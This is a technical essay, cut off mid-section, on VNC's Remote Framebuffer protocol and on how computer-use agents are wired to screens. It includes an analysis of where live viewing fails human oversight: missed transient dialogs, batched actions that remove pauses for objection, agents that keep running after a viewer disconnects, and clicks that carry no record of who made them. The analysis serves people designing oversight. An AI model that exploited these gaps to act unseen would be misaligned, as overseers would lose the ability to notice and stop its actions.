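# VNC-style screen and input relay as an interface for computer-use agents, and the human oversight it permits

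## Remote desktops, computer-use agents and human oversight

Virtual Network Computing (VNC) is a system for operating one computer from another over a network. The remote computer sends pictures of its screen to the user's computer, which sends back the user's key presses and mouse movements. People have used VNC since the late 1990s to reach an office machine from home or to repair a colleague's computer remotely. More recently, AI companies have begun to offer models that operate computers in much the same way. The model receives a picture of a screen and responds with a click or a few typed words. Many of these models work while a person watches, quite often through VNC.

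A framebuffer is the block of memory that holds the colour of every pixel on a screen. The VNC server is the program on the controlled computer that sends out the contents of the framebuffer and accepts input for the machine. The viewer is the program through which someone sees and controls the remote screen. The two communicate using RFB, the Remote Framebuffer protocol. Richardson and Levine (2011) point out in *The Remote Framebuffer Protocol* that a protocol that works at the level of the framebuffer suits every windowing system and application. RFB sends the display of an old accounts package in the same form as that of a web browser, as rectangles of pixels.

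### Where VNC came from

VNC was developed at the Olivetti & Oracle Research Laboratory in Cambridge, England, which the Italian computer maker Olivetti had set up in 1986, according to the University of Cambridge. The laboratory's staff already had a system, Teleporting, that could move the windows of a running program from one display to another, but it depended on the X Window System, the usual graphics layer of Unix. *Virtual Network Computing* (Richardson, Stafford-Fraser and colleagues, 1998) lists several problems with X. It needed a heavy piece of software on the display machine, its security was weak enough that most administrators blocked its traffic at the edge of their sites, and programs started extremely slowly over long-distance links. X was also not the graphics system of Windows, which more and more computers were running.

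VNC began with the Videotile, a flat screen with a pen and a fast network connection that the laboratory built in 1994 to show good-quality video. As an experiment, the researchers treated a remote computer's screen as another video source and sent it to the tile. This worked surprisingly well but used a great deal of bandwidth, so they changed the sending end to transmit only the parts of the screen that had changed. That idea developed into the VNC protocol. When Java appeared in 1995, they wrote a six-kilobyte viewer for web browsers in a day. The Olivetti & Oracle Research Lab (1998) explained on its website that it called the network computer "virtual" because the viewer was a Videotile made purely of software, which people could create or delete at will.

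The laboratory gave the program away. In *A Free Program for Control Freaks*, Savetz (1998) describes finding a visiting friend at a Mac in the office, running programs on the friend's own Windows computer some 350 miles away. Two of the people behind VNC founded a company, RealVNC, in 2002. The University of Cambridge's case study *RealVNC* reports that the company has sold over 300 million licences in more than 175 countries. Most of its examples are routine. A law firm's helpdesk in London uses the software to support offices in Abu Dhabi, Brussels, Paris and Singapore, and resolves 95% of their computer problems this way. Police in Alexandria, Virginia, get their vehicles' computers repaired while officers stay on patrol. More unusually, Telesat Canada's engineers use it to reach the networks behind 25 satellites, and the Keck Observatory uses it to display screens from telescope systems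 near the 4,200-metre summit of Mauna Kea.

In the 1998 design of VNC, the viewer keeps nothing that the session needs, so a person can disconnect, reconnect from another continent and find the desktop still running with its programs open. Several viewers can also display and use one desktop at once, which the laboratory wanted for people working together at a distance. Both features were conveniences for office workers. When one of the users is a machine, they allow it to keep working while nobody is watching, and allow a person to watch or use the same desktop alongside it.

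### What a computer-use agent does

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its user interface, usually by working from screenshots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, places five of them, including Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, in a separate category because they work mainly through a browser or a computer's interface. The index rates this category as riskier than the others because these agents can run in the background, start in response to events and carry out transactions directly.

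OpenAI's developer guide gives an example in which the model looks up the details of a parcel. A web page shows that order 1042 is ready, with the rest hidden under a line reading "Show pickup details". The model's instructions are to open those details and report the locker and the pickup code. It first requests a screenshot, then returns a left click with pixel coordinates. A program on the developer's side checks that the point lies inside the "Show pickup details" control and clicks there. The page expands, the model receives a new screenshot, and it reports locker 18 and code 6249. Before reporting success, the developer's script checks the page directly to confirm that the details are open, rather than relying on the model's report.

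The harness is the program between the model and the computer. It takes screenshots for the model and carries out the actions that the model returns. The model itself has no connection to the computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, states that the developer's application receives each request, turns it into a real action and sends back the result, and that this cycle repeats without input from the user. An OpenAI example that uses rented desktops has the same arrangement. Anyone who wants to stop an agent therefore has to stop the harness, because the desktop is only where the agent's actions take effect.

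A harness can also supply more than pictures. In the OpenAI guide's second exercise, the model makes a visitor's badge. It gets the text of the page and a list of labelled controls, a text box for the name and a button to create the badge, and it picks a control by its label instead of by coordinates. This is an example of structured access, which means reading or operating software through its page structure, accessibility data, scripts or programming interface instead of its pixels. The advantage of pixels, as the Cambridge researchers found, is that a program needs no special preparation for someone to use it through its screen. Structured access is less general but more exact.

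### The person as a second party

Computer-use agents closely resemble VNC. In both, the controller receives an image of the screen and sends back keyboard and pointer actions, and neither requires any knowledge of the software being operated. In ordinary VNC, the controller is a person, who is usually the only party connected. With a computer-use agent, the controller is a model working through a harness, and the person becomes a second party who may or may not be present.

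*Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) describes trying Anthropic's first public demonstration on the day of its release. The demonstration ran a Linux desktop and a VNC server in a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's own machine. Its web page had a chat panel on the left and a large view of the desktop on the right, shown through noVNC, a viewer that runs in a browser. Willison asked the model to go to his website and search for pelicans, and watched it do so. The right-hand panel is a live view, which shows a person the agent's screen as it changes and may or may not let them send input.

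The agent in that demonstration did not need the panel, because its harness moved the mouse with an ordinary Linux utility. The VNC server was there for the human. In an example from the documentation of Modal, a cloud-computing company, the agent library normally runs the browser "headless", with no visible display. Modal adds a virtual screen and a VNC server because "we want to watch the browser in real time." One of OpenAI's set-up recipes gives the developer a desktop to see and control in a browser tab, while another starts no VNC server and leaves the developer to save occasional screenshots. An agent could do the same job in either setup. A live view is therefore optional, and whoever provides it also decides what the person watching can do.

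### Seeing, stopping and taking the controls

A person using an ordinary remote desktop viewer doesn't have to think about oversight, because she sees the screen, can stop by lifting her hand from the mouse, and already has the controls. When a model is the controller, these become three separate powers: to see what is happening, to stop it, and to take the controls.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. They distinguish halting a process from correcting an output, and they treat handover, where a human takes over from a system that has failed or reached its limits, separately. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person who oversees a system need not be the person who uses it. For example, an employee might give an agent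 its task while a supervisor watches the live view.

The reason for keeping the powers apart is clearest in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer needs, among other things, both "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the situation to see what to do and when, and "causal power", which means being able to make a difference to it. A mere observer has no causal power, and neither does someone with what they call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A live view provides only part of epistemic access, since a person can see a screen without understanding what the agent is about to do.

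A person may be able to watch an agent without being able to stop it. In one OpenAI example, an agent fills in a web form and the harness records the whole session as a video, which can only be played back after the agent has acted. A live view is better, but it does not by itself let the viewer intervene. A user who closes the viewer does not stop the agent, because VNC was designed to keep the desktop running after a viewer disconnects, and the harness carries on as before.

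It is also possible to stop an agent without seeing its screen. OpenAI advises developers to set limits on steps, time or cost and to support cancellation, and its sample loop stops after 20 responses from the model. But a person with only a cancel button has little information for deciding when to press it, and afterwards may not know whether the agent submitted a form complete, half-filled or not at all.

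A viewer that accepts input lets a person type and click, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing the same. VNC has always allowed two parties to type at once, and if they do so in one document, they will garble the text. OpenAI's recipe for a desktop with a viewer, in which a script types a short note into an editor, includes an instruction to wait for the command to finish before typing in the viewer again. For a person to take over in a useful sense, something that acts on the harness must hold the agent back while the person uses the keyboard and pointer. OpenAI's booking demonstration, in which an agent fills in a fictional reservation, therefore gives the user separate options to watch, take control, return control or stop.

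Having the controls also doesn't make up for not having watched. Gaube and colleagues say that a safe handover needs "situational awareness", an understanding of what is happening at that moment. A person who takes the mouse forty steps into a task has to work from whatever the agent has already done, which may include a wrong date entered three pages back. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. That illusion seems to me likely to arise with a live view, because it looks so much like the desktops people are used to controlling.

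### Two senses of "sound"

Whether relaying screen images and input is a sound way to run an agent depends on whether the standard is reliability or human oversight. The relay is reliable if the agent, given the images, keyboard and pointer, consistently does what the user asked. It is adequate for oversight if a person watching live can notice an error, stop the agent and take over before the harm is done.

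An interface can work well for the agent but make human oversight difficult, or the reverse. A headless browser, the default in the agent library that Modal's example uses, works for the agent but gives a person nothing to watch. Anthropic's tool lets Claude return several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which reduces waiting between steps but also removes the pauses in which a person could object. Because one turn can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to check before each action. An agent that stopped after every click would be fairly easy to supervise, but it would be slow, clumsy and not very useful.

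Anthropic warns that Claude may get coordinates wrong and sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It advises against using the computer-use tool without human oversight for tasks that demand perfect precision or involve sensitive information. The less reliable the agent is, the more depends on the person watching. This raises the questions of whether an agent that works from screenshots and acts only through keys and a pointer can operate software dependably, and whether a person watching the screen can tell that the agent is going wrong in time to stop it and take the controls.

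## How VNC carries the screen and the input

A session in VNC's protocol, RFB, begins with a short set-up exchange, after which screen updates and input flow independently. Richardson and Wood described nearly all of this in *The RFB Protocol* (1998), and Richardson and Levine kept the design in their 2011 internet specification.

### Opening a session

The viewer normally connects to port 5900 on the controlled computer. The server first sends a line of text, such as "RFB 003.008", giving the highest version of the protocol it supports, and the viewer replies with the version to use. The only published versions are 3.3, 3.7 and 3.8. Some developers invented other version numbers to signal private extensions, so programs now have to treat any unknown number as 3.3, and nobody can introduce a 3.9 without breaking older software. Developers instead add most new features through the list of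 image formats that the viewer sends to the server. This list can include "pseudo-encodings", which look like formats but announce support for an extension. Older servers ignore the ones they don't recognise.

Next the server lists the kinds of security it offers, the viewer picks one (which may involve a password), and the server reports success or failure. The viewer then sends one byte saying whether other viewers may stay connected. The server replies with the width and height of the framebuffer, how it stores colours, and a name for the desktop. It doesn't send a list of open windows or running programs, and it hasn't sent any pixels yet.

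From then on, each side sends messages as it needs to. The viewer can send a click without waiting for a picture, and the pictures it receives aren't linked to particular clicks.

### Rectangles of pixels

RFB has only one drawing instruction, which Richardson and Levine give as "put a rectangle of pixel data at a given x,y position". An update is a batch of these rectangles. Each has a 12-byte header with its position, its size and a code for its encoding, which is how the server packed the pixels. An update takes the viewer's copy of the screen from one complete state to the next, rather like a frame of video, but Richardson and colleagues note that it usually changes only a small area.

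The simplest encoding is "raw", in which the server sends every pixel in order, row by row. A screen of 1024 by 768 has 786,432 pixels. RFB allows 8, 16 or 32 bits for each, so full colour takes four bytes, and 60 complete screens a second would require

1024 × 768 × 4 × 60 = 188,743,680 bytes per second,

or about 1.5 gigabits per second. An office network running at 100 megabits per second could manage roughly four such screens a second.

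Real desktops need far less, because much of the screen is blank and most of it stays the same from moment to moment, which the other encodings exploit. When a user scrolls a document, the server can use CopyRect, which tells the viewer to copy a rectangle it already has to a new position. Moving an area of 1000 by 700 pixels takes 2.8 megabytes in raw form but 16 bytes with CopyRect, including the header. The server must also send the newly exposed strip. TRLE divides the screen into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, each of which takes 1,024 bytes in raw full colour. A tile that is all one colour takes four bytes with TRLE, and a tile of plain black text on white takes 39: one for the tile's type, six for the two colours and 32 for the pixels, at one bit each. ZRLE uses larger tiles and compresses the result with zlib, a general-purpose compression library.

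In *The Performance of Remote Display Mechanisms for Thin-Client Computing*, Yang, Nieh and colleagues (2002) loaded a series of web pages through six remote-display systems, including VNC. Over a 100-megabit-per-second network, VNC took about half a second per page with its usual encoding and more than four seconds with raw pixels. The tests used 450 MHz Pentium II computers, so neither figure describes a present-day system.

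Some newer versions of VNC also throw away detail. TurboVNC, which its developers built for 3D graphics and video, uses JPEG compression. Warp2Search, a software news site, reports that it sends over 50 million pixels a second on a network of 100 megabits per second. That is slightly more than the 47 million in the calculation above, at about two bits per pixel instead of 32. The site calls the picture "perceptually lossless", meaning that a person shouldn't notice the loss, though the pixels in the viewer no longer exactly match those on the server. On a broadband line of 5 megabits per second, the speed falls to between 10 and 12 million pixels a second and the quality drops visibly, so someone checking the small print on a remote form over a poor connection sees an approximation of it.

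### The server waits for a request

In the basic protocol, a server may send an update only after the viewer requests one. This request is one of three types of short message that make up most of what a viewer sends.

| Message | Length | Fields, in order |
|---|---|---|
| FramebufferUpdateRequest | 10 bytes | type (1 byte, value 3), incremental flag (1), x (2), y (2), width (2), height (2) |
| KeyEvent | 8 bytes | type (1 byte, value 4), down flag (1), padding (2), key (4) |
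| PointerEvent | 6 bytes | type (1 byte, value 5), button mask (1), x (2), y (2) |

The incremental flag determines what the server sends back. With the flag at zero, the server sends the whole requested area as soon as it can. A viewer needs this at the start of a session, or if it has lost part of its copy of the screen. With the flag at one, the server sends only what has changed. If nothing has changed, it keeps the request until something does, and Richardson and Levine warn that this wait may be indefinite.

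Taylor and Pasquale, in *Improving Video Performance in VNC Under Latency Conditions*, describe how TightVNC, a common version of VNC, tracks and sends screen changes. Whenever a program draws on the screen, the server adds the affected area to a "modified region". When the client requests a rectangle of the screen, the server sends the current contents of any part that overlaps the modified region, then removes that part from the region. If several requests arrive before anything changes, the server answers them all with one update.

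Suppose a word processor shows "Saving..." for a tenth of a second, just after the server has sent an update. While the viewer is drawing that update and its next request is on the way, the message disappears. The server has marked that patch of screen as modified, so when the request arrives, it sends the patch as it now looks, without the message. The viewer then shows the current screen correctly, with no sign that the message ever appeared.

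The designers deliberately let slow connections skip intermediate screen states. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a user dragging a window. On a fast network it moves smoothly, while over a modem it appears at only a few positions along the way and so reaches its final place sooner than if every position were drawn. This suits the person dragging the window, who already knows what happened in between, but it works less well for someone watching another's work. If an agent opens a confirmation box and immediately dismisses it, a viewer on a slow connection may see the form and then the receipt, but miss the confirmation box, which a supervisor would most want to see.

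Taylor and Pasquale measured how network delay slows VNC's screen updates. They played an episode of the television series *Angel* through VNC, using raw encoding, and added artificial delay to the network. With no added delay, the median gap between updates was 77 milliseconds, or about 13 updates a second. Adding 20 milliseconds of delay raised the gap to 139 milliseconds. Adding 100 raised it to 621, fewer than two updates a second, and they described the video as completely unwatchable. One extra round trip per update can't explain so large an increase. The updates averaged about 0.9 megabytes, so each one probably needed several round trips.

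Raw video is close to the worst case for VNC. Taylor and Pasquale cite earlier research in which 70% of input events came more than a tenth of a second apart and most changed very few pixels, so ordinary office work suffers much less. In tests by Yang and colleagues, VNC lost video frames even on a fast network, at 100 megabits per second, because the viewer's computer was too busy to request each one before the server overwrote it.

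### Extensions that change the timing

The basic scheme allows at most one update per round trip, according to Ossman (2016) in *Development*, a set of notes for programmers working on the open-source TigerVNC. If a message takes a fifth of a second to reach the server and return, the viewer gets at most five updates a second, however much bandwidth it has.

Taylor and Pasquale worked around this without altering either program. They placed a small relay next to the server, which requested updates locally and passed them on without waiting for the distant viewer. With 100 milliseconds of delay, the median gap fell from 621 milliseconds to 83, and the video became smooth. They point out that no such method can shorten the time between a user's click and the arrival of a picture showing its result.

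The ContinuousUpdates extension builds a similar idea into the protocol. It is described in vncdotool's *The RFB Protocol*, a longer specification that comes with a tool for controlling VNC from scripts. The viewer sends one message to turn on continuous updates for an area of the screen, and the server then sends updates for that area as needed and ignores incremental requests. A companion extension, Fence, lets either side mark a point in the stream of messages. The other side must reply, and the sender can require it to process all earlier messages before replying. The server can also use the replies to judge how far the viewer has fallen behind, which it needs to know once it no longer waits for requests. RFB has many other extensions, and the volunteers who maintain rfbproto's *VNC/RFB Protocol Specification* aim to document them all.

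Continuous sending makes gaps in the picture less likely, but the server can still skip some states of the screen. Xtigervnc, a TigerVNC server with its own virtual screen, normally waits a millisecond after a change so that it can merge any others that follow, according to its manual in Debian Linux. Another TigerVNC program, x0tigervncserver, shares an existing screen and has to check it repeatedly for changes. Debian's manual gives a default of 30 milliseconds per cycle, which the program may adjust to limit its processor use. If something appears and vanishes between two checks, no viewer receives it, however fast the connection is.

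### Keys and clicks

Input is simpler. Nobody has to request it, and the viewer sends a message whenever the user presses or releases a key or a button, or moves the pointer. To click the left button at a point 140 pixels from the left of the screen and 247 from the top, the viewer sends two PointerEvents:

- Press: `05 01 00 8C 00 F7`
- Release: `05 00 00 8C 00 F7`

The values are in hexadecimal, where each digit runs from 0 to 15. The first byte, 05, marks the message as a PointerEvent. In the second byte, each bit stands for one button, and 01 means the left button is down and the others are up. The next two bytes give the horizontal position, 140 (8C is 8 × 16 + 12), and the last two give the vertical position, 247 (F7 is 15 × 16 + 7). The release message differs only in its second byte, which is zero because no button is down.

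The release message is identical to the one the viewer would send if the user moved the pointer to that spot without touching a button. A PointerEvent describes the state of the mouse at one moment, so a click is a change from one message to the next. RFB has no message for a double click or a drag either. A double click is two presses and two releases close together, and a drag is a series of messages with the button down and the position changing. Each step of the scroll wheel is sent as a press and release of button 4 or 5. The message has only eight bits for buttons, which left out the back and forward buttons on many mice. Fernandez (2023), in *Forward and back mouse button support*, proposed to TigerVNC's developers an extension with a longer pointer message that includes them.

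The viewer also sends a KeyEvent message when a key goes down and another when it comes up. For a capital A, the first message is `04 01 00 00 00 00 00 41`, and the second is the same except that its second byte is zero. The last four bytes identify the character or key using the X Window System's numbering, even if neither computer runs X. Typing "Hello" therefore takes ten messages, or 80 bytes, plus any for the Shift key.

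The viewer sends characters rather than keyboard positions, so the server sometimes has to simulate extra key presses. For example, # has its own key on a British keyboard but needs Shift and 3 on an American one. An American server that receives # from a British viewer may have to simulate pressing Shift, or the program will get a 3. The server also can't distinguish a held key from one whose release message was delayed by the network, so vncdotool's specification makes the viewer, which is next to the real keyboard, responsible for repeating a held key.

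### The session stays on the server

A VNC desktop keeps running after its viewer disconnects because the viewer holds only a copy of the pixels, which it can replace at any time with a full update request. But the server doesn't store the updates that a disconnected viewer misses. A person who disconnects from a working agent at noon and reconnects at one sees only the current screen. If the agent spent the hour sending messages and then closed the mail program, that person may see an empty desktop.

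VNC servers differ in what they do when a viewer disconnects. The x11vnc server shows an existing X desktop to a remote viewer and, according to Debian's manual, exits as soon as that viewer disconnects unless it was started with the option "-forever". The desktop keeps running, because x11vnc only shared it. A supervisor whose connection drops could therefore be unable to check on an agent that is still working. A TigerVNC manual from Arch Linux describes an option that shuts the server down after a set time with no viewer connected. The default is zero, which disables the option, so anyone who wants the session to end when nobody is watching has to set it.

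### What the messages leave out

RFB carries no information about what the pixels depict. A "Delete" button and a photograph of one both reach the viewer as rectangles of pixels, and only the shade of grey shows that a button is disabled. Yang and colleagues contrast this with systems such as X, which have to distinguish text from pictures because they handle fonts and images separately. The one exception is the clipboard, since the server can send text copied on the remote computer as characters, although the basic protocol covers only Latin-1, which excludes Greek, Russian and Chinese. The viewer has to interpret everything else from its appearance, which people do without effort but an agent working from screenshots has to be good at.

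The server also sends no acknowledgement of input. Its four basic messages carry screen updates, colour tables, clipboard text and a bell, and none of them confirms that a click did anything. The network connection underneath RFB makes sure that the bytes arrive, but they may arrive while the program is frozen or a dialog box is blocking the button. The viewer can only look at what the screen does next. If the screen doesn't change, the server has nothing to send, and the viewer can't tell whether the click failed, worked invisibly or hasn't taken effect yet. A viewer could send a fence after the click, and the reply would confirm that the server had processed the click, but not that the right form had opened.

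Extension designers have added replies where they thought them necessary. If a viewer asks to change the size of the remote screen, one extension requires the server to report whether the change succeeded and, if not, to give a reason, such as a lack of resources. It also includes a code for whether a change of size came from this viewer, another viewer or the server's side. The server sends no such reply to a click, even one that transfers money. This was reasonable when the person clicking was also looking at the screen and would click again if nothing happened.

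A viewer can't make its input conditional. A PointerEvent gives a position and the state of the mouse buttons, but it can't specify that a click should count only if the "Save" button is still there. The server applies the click to whatever is at that position when the message arrives. A program could check its copy of the screen before clicking, but that copy may already be out of date, and the screen can change while the message is on its way.

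The six-byte pointer message also has no field for who clicked. Richardson and Levine expressly allow software to generate input events, such as a program that turns handwriting into key presses. The Cambridge laboratory's Videotile already worked that way in 1998. A server with two viewers connected can tell which connection a message came from, but the message is the same whether a person moved a mouse or a model chose the coordinates. If a harness operates the mouse from inside the controlled computer, as in Anthropic's first demonstration, the agent's clicks never pass through RFB, and a person watching through VNC sees only their effects on the screen.

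## How agents are connected to a screen

A VNC viewer holds its connection open and keeps requesting new pixels for as long as someone is using it. Most computer-use agents today work in turns instead, so the model receives nothing from the screen between one screenshot and the next, even if the screen changes.

### The agent loop

One of the examples in Anthropic's documentation asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends Claude this request together with a list of 17 actions it may ask for, including clicks, drags, typing, scrolling and waiting. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, has a shorter list of nine, but the loop is the same:

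1. The model asks for a screenshot, as it often does on the first turn.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends back the image.
3. The model returns an action. To open the web browser, Claude asks for a left click at (512, 742), which means 512 pixels from the left edge of the image and 742 from the top.
4. The harness clicks there on the real desktop, captures the screen again and sends the new image.
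5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model replies without asking for an action.

That last reply ends the loop even if there is no picture of a cat on the desktop. Anthropic's sample program also stops after ten rounds by default, to prevent a large bill if the agent goes wrong.

The model accounts for most of the time an agent takes to complete a task. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used set of Linux desktop tasks. GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task and returned actions about six times, or once every 15 seconds. Carrying out the actions and delivering the screenshots took less than 13 seconds per task, and most of that was waiting. In two common test systems, a click and the screenshot that follows it take about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, including a fixed two-second pause that gives menus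 time to open. Without the pause, the screenshot might show the screen as it was before the click.

The harness also determines how many earlier screenshots the model can see. Each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for text and images, and a long task produces dozens of screenshots. Harnesses therefore drop the older ones. The harness that Aggarwal and colleagues used for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, keeps the current screenshot and the two before it, and reduces the rest of the session to text. An agent on page six of a form may therefore no longer have a screenshot of page one.

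### Several actions per turn

Earlier versions of both companies' tools returned one action per turn. The replacement for OpenAI's preview version returns a list of actions, which the harness runs in order before it takes the next screenshot. Anthropic made a similar change in the version of its tool dated August 2026, though developers can still limit Claude to one action per turn.

In the cat example, Claude returns a batch of actions that clicks near the top of the screen, types "pictures of cats" and requests a screenshot. It has to plan the typing before it can see whether the click put the cursor in the right box. If the click missed, the words go wherever the cursor is. Anthropic tells developers to run the actions in order, stop at the first failure and report the remaining actions to Claude as not executed.

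This rule only covers failures that the harness can detect, such as coordinates beyond the edge of the screen. If the harness clicks the wrong button, it detects no error and returns "OK". As in VNC, the next picture is the only evidence of what the action did, and the model gets fewer pictures when actions are batched.

On the OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting performed about 20 actions per task in seven batches. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action per turn, with a screenshot after each, it scored the same 91.6% and needed fewer actions, 16.5 on average, but took 183 seconds per task instead of 127.

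This agent was no less accurate when it typed and clicked without checking the screen between actions, though checking after every action added less than a minute per task. That figure is useful to anyone who wants an agent to pause after each action so that a person can object, but it excludes the time the person takes and comes from one model on mostly short tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of longer tasks, the same model at the same setting averaged 194 actions in 53 batches, so a screenshot after every action would add much more time.

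### Shrunken screenshots and other translation errors

Models accept images only up to a certain size. Recent Claude models take up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. Anthropic also divides each image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and allows at most 4,784 of them. A "4K" monitor has 3840 by 2160 pixels, so the harness has to shrink the screenshot by a factor of

2576 ÷ 3840 ≈ 0.671,

which gives an image of 2576 by 1449. That is 92 squares by 52, or exactly 4,784.

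The model's coordinates refer to the shrunken image, so the harness has to convert them back by dividing by the same factor. If Claude outputs a click at (2000, 1200), the matching point on the real screen is about (2981, 1789). Without the conversion, the click lands nearly 1,000 pixels too far left and almost 600 too high. The error is always up and to the left and is smallest near the top-left corner, so a developer can mistake it for slight inaccuracy in the agent's clicks. Apple's Retina displays need a separate correction because their screenshots have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicks.

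Earlier versions of Anthropic's tool shrank oversized screenshots automatically. The current one rejects them, so the developer must shrink them and convert the coordinates. OpenAI accepts images of up to 10.24 million pixels, enough for a 4K screen, and recommends full resolution because it makes clicks more accurate.

Shrinking also blurs small text. Claude can request a "zoom", in which the harness sends one region of the screen at full resolution, but the model must still give coordinates relative to the full screenshot. The simplest solution is to use a desktop small enough that its screenshots need no shrinking. Anthropic suggests 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 720 for general work.

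Harnesses can also spoil a correct answer by delivering the wrong input or none. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test program that recorded the key presses and clicks it received, and compared them with the ones they had requested. They tried 94 kinds of input through a common method, in which the harness sends commands over the network to PyAutoGUI, a Python library that operates the mouse and keyboard. Eleven failed; for example, a request to type "<" produced ">", and accented letters disappeared.

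The harnesses for particular models had worse errors. When a Gemini model asked to scroll down five wheel clicks, its harness scrolled up 600. The harness for Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before a click that needed it. It also silently discarded every request after the first in a turn, so only the first request in a batch ran. All of these errors would look like the model's fault to someone watching the screen. After its faults were corrected, the shared input system passed every test.

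### The agent as a VNC client

The most direct way to connect an agent to a screen is to give it the viewer's place in a VNC session. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform for training and testing AI agents, did this with a thousand games, websites and other programs, each running behind a VNC server. At every step, the agent received an array of pixels and returned a list of VNC events, such as pressing the Up arrow. OpenAI liked VNC because it worked with any program, which was much the same reason its inventors had liked it.

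OpenAI wanted one process to run 20 Universe environments at once, each sending 60 frames a second at 1024 by 768 pixels. Copying every frame in full would have moved about three gigabytes a second through memory, so the engineers wrote their own VNC client, which updated its copy of each screen incrementally. Atari games usually reached 60 frames a second over a local network and about 20 over the public internet.

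OpenAI gave the agent's average reaction time over the internet as about 150 milliseconds:

110 (for the picture to arrive) + 10 (to choose an action) + 30 (for the action to take effect) = 150.

A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react. The agent's reaction time fell to 80 milliseconds on a local network and 40 on a single machine. After an hour of training, one agent scored +17 out of 21 at the video game Pong with the game running at four times its usual speed. People scored −11 on the same version.

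The agents were much less capable at ordinary computer work. OpenAI reported that they were mostly still learning to use buttons, lists and sliders, and could solve some browser tasks only when they copied recorded human demonstrations. Today's agents are better at this work but much slower. In Universe, the connection took 140 of the 150 milliseconds and the decision took 10, while GPT-6 Astra takes about 15 seconds between sets of actions, nearly all of it on the decision. A model that slow gains little from 60 frames a second, which is probably why most harnesses now send single screenshots.

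Universe let people and agents share a desktop, so a developer could connect a viewer while the agent was playing and either watch or use the keyboard and mouse alongside it. The developers recorded human demonstrations by saving the VNC traffic. OpenAI's current guide still lists VNC among the existing systems that a developer can let a model operate, so the design remains possible, but neither company's standard loop depends on it.

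### Screenshots for the agent, VNC for the person

In the more common design, the harness takes screenshots and clicks inside the controlled computer, and only the person uses VNC. OpenAI's guide gives instructions for setting up a container this way, with an Ubuntu desktop and three programs. Xvfb creates a virtual screen, which is a framebuffer in memory. Firefox runs on that screen, and x11vnc shares it through port 5900.

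When the model asks to click a link, the harness sends a command into the container that moves the pointer on the virtual screen and presses the button. Firefox responds as it would to a real mouse and draws the new page in the framebuffer. The harness then captures the framebuffer as an image file and sends it to the model. Separately, x11vnc detects the changed pixels and sends them to the person's viewer. The noVNC viewer runs in a web page and can't connect to port 5900 directly, so a small bridging program relays its traffic.

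Anthropic's reference implementation, the demonstration that Willison tried, also runs its desktop on Xvfb, and Modal's browser example follows the same plan.

The two routes also deliver different pictures. The person sees the screen continuously, while the model receives occasional screenshots, which may be scaled down. The agent would miss a warning that appeared and vanished between two screenshots, even though the person could see it.

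A person's input reaches the same virtual screen through x11vnc, but the basic loop doesn't report it to the model. If someone closes a tab through the viewer, the next screenshot shows the tab gone. Without a note from the developer's program, the model has to infer whether a person closed it, the browser crashed or its own last click landed in the wrong place.

### Reading the page and writing scripts

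An agent that uses structured access may hardly need a screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to identify web agents, sorts them by what they read. Some read screenshots, and others read a page's HTML code or the DOM, the browser's internal outline of the page. Others read the accessibility tree, a shorter outline of buttons, links, fields and their labels that browsers provide to software for disabled users. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll down to find a button below the edge of the window, but one that reads an outline can find it right away if the outline includes that part of the page.

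The model can also write programs. OpenAI describes a harness in which the model writes short scripts for Playwright, a library that controls web browsers, and requests a screenshot only when it needs one. OpenAI recommends this for tasks that involve repetition or conditional logic. For example, an agent using the mouse to download 60 invoices has to open and save each one, but a script can do it with a loop of a few lines.

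Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself and doesn't need a full desktop. It notes that Claude typically has a command line and a text editor alongside the ordinary computer-use tool. An agent with those tools can rewrite a folder of files without changing anything on the desktop shown in the live view.

### Pixels against structured access

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that many important programs have incomplete or inaccessible programming interfaces, but that an agent can still use them through the screen.

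Web pages have a structure that agents can read, but it is often incomplete. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on archived web pages, argues that screenshots represent modern sites more faithfully than text does, because the sites rely on icons, widgets and "canvas" areas that are drawn like pictures. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) says that many sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines, so their accessibility trees have gaps.

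The advantage of structured access is precision. An agent that selects the "Total Weight (kg)" field by its label can't click in the wrong place, and a payment command can take the amount and account as separate values that a program can check before the payment is made. The survey lists several things that can change the effect of a click, including window layout, which window has keyboard focus, and a badly timed notification.

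General benchmark scores don't show which approach works better. According to the survey, the best agent in the original OSWorld study completed fewer than 12.2% of 369 tasks, against 72.4% for people. Aggarwal and colleagues report that by September 2026, leading models were scoring between 78.7% and 86.1% on a corrected version. This improvement makes it hard to argue that agents can't work from pixels. But Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. It also warned that differences in scores may come from skill with the terminal and Python rather than with the graphical interface. To separate these skills, researchers have to give agents the same tasks through different interfaces.

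#### Three controlled comparisons

*MCPWorld* (2025) compared agents that used only the screen, only structured tools, or both. The tools followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. The screen-only agent completed 70.65% of the tasks, the tools-only agent 53.23%, and the agent with both 75.12%.

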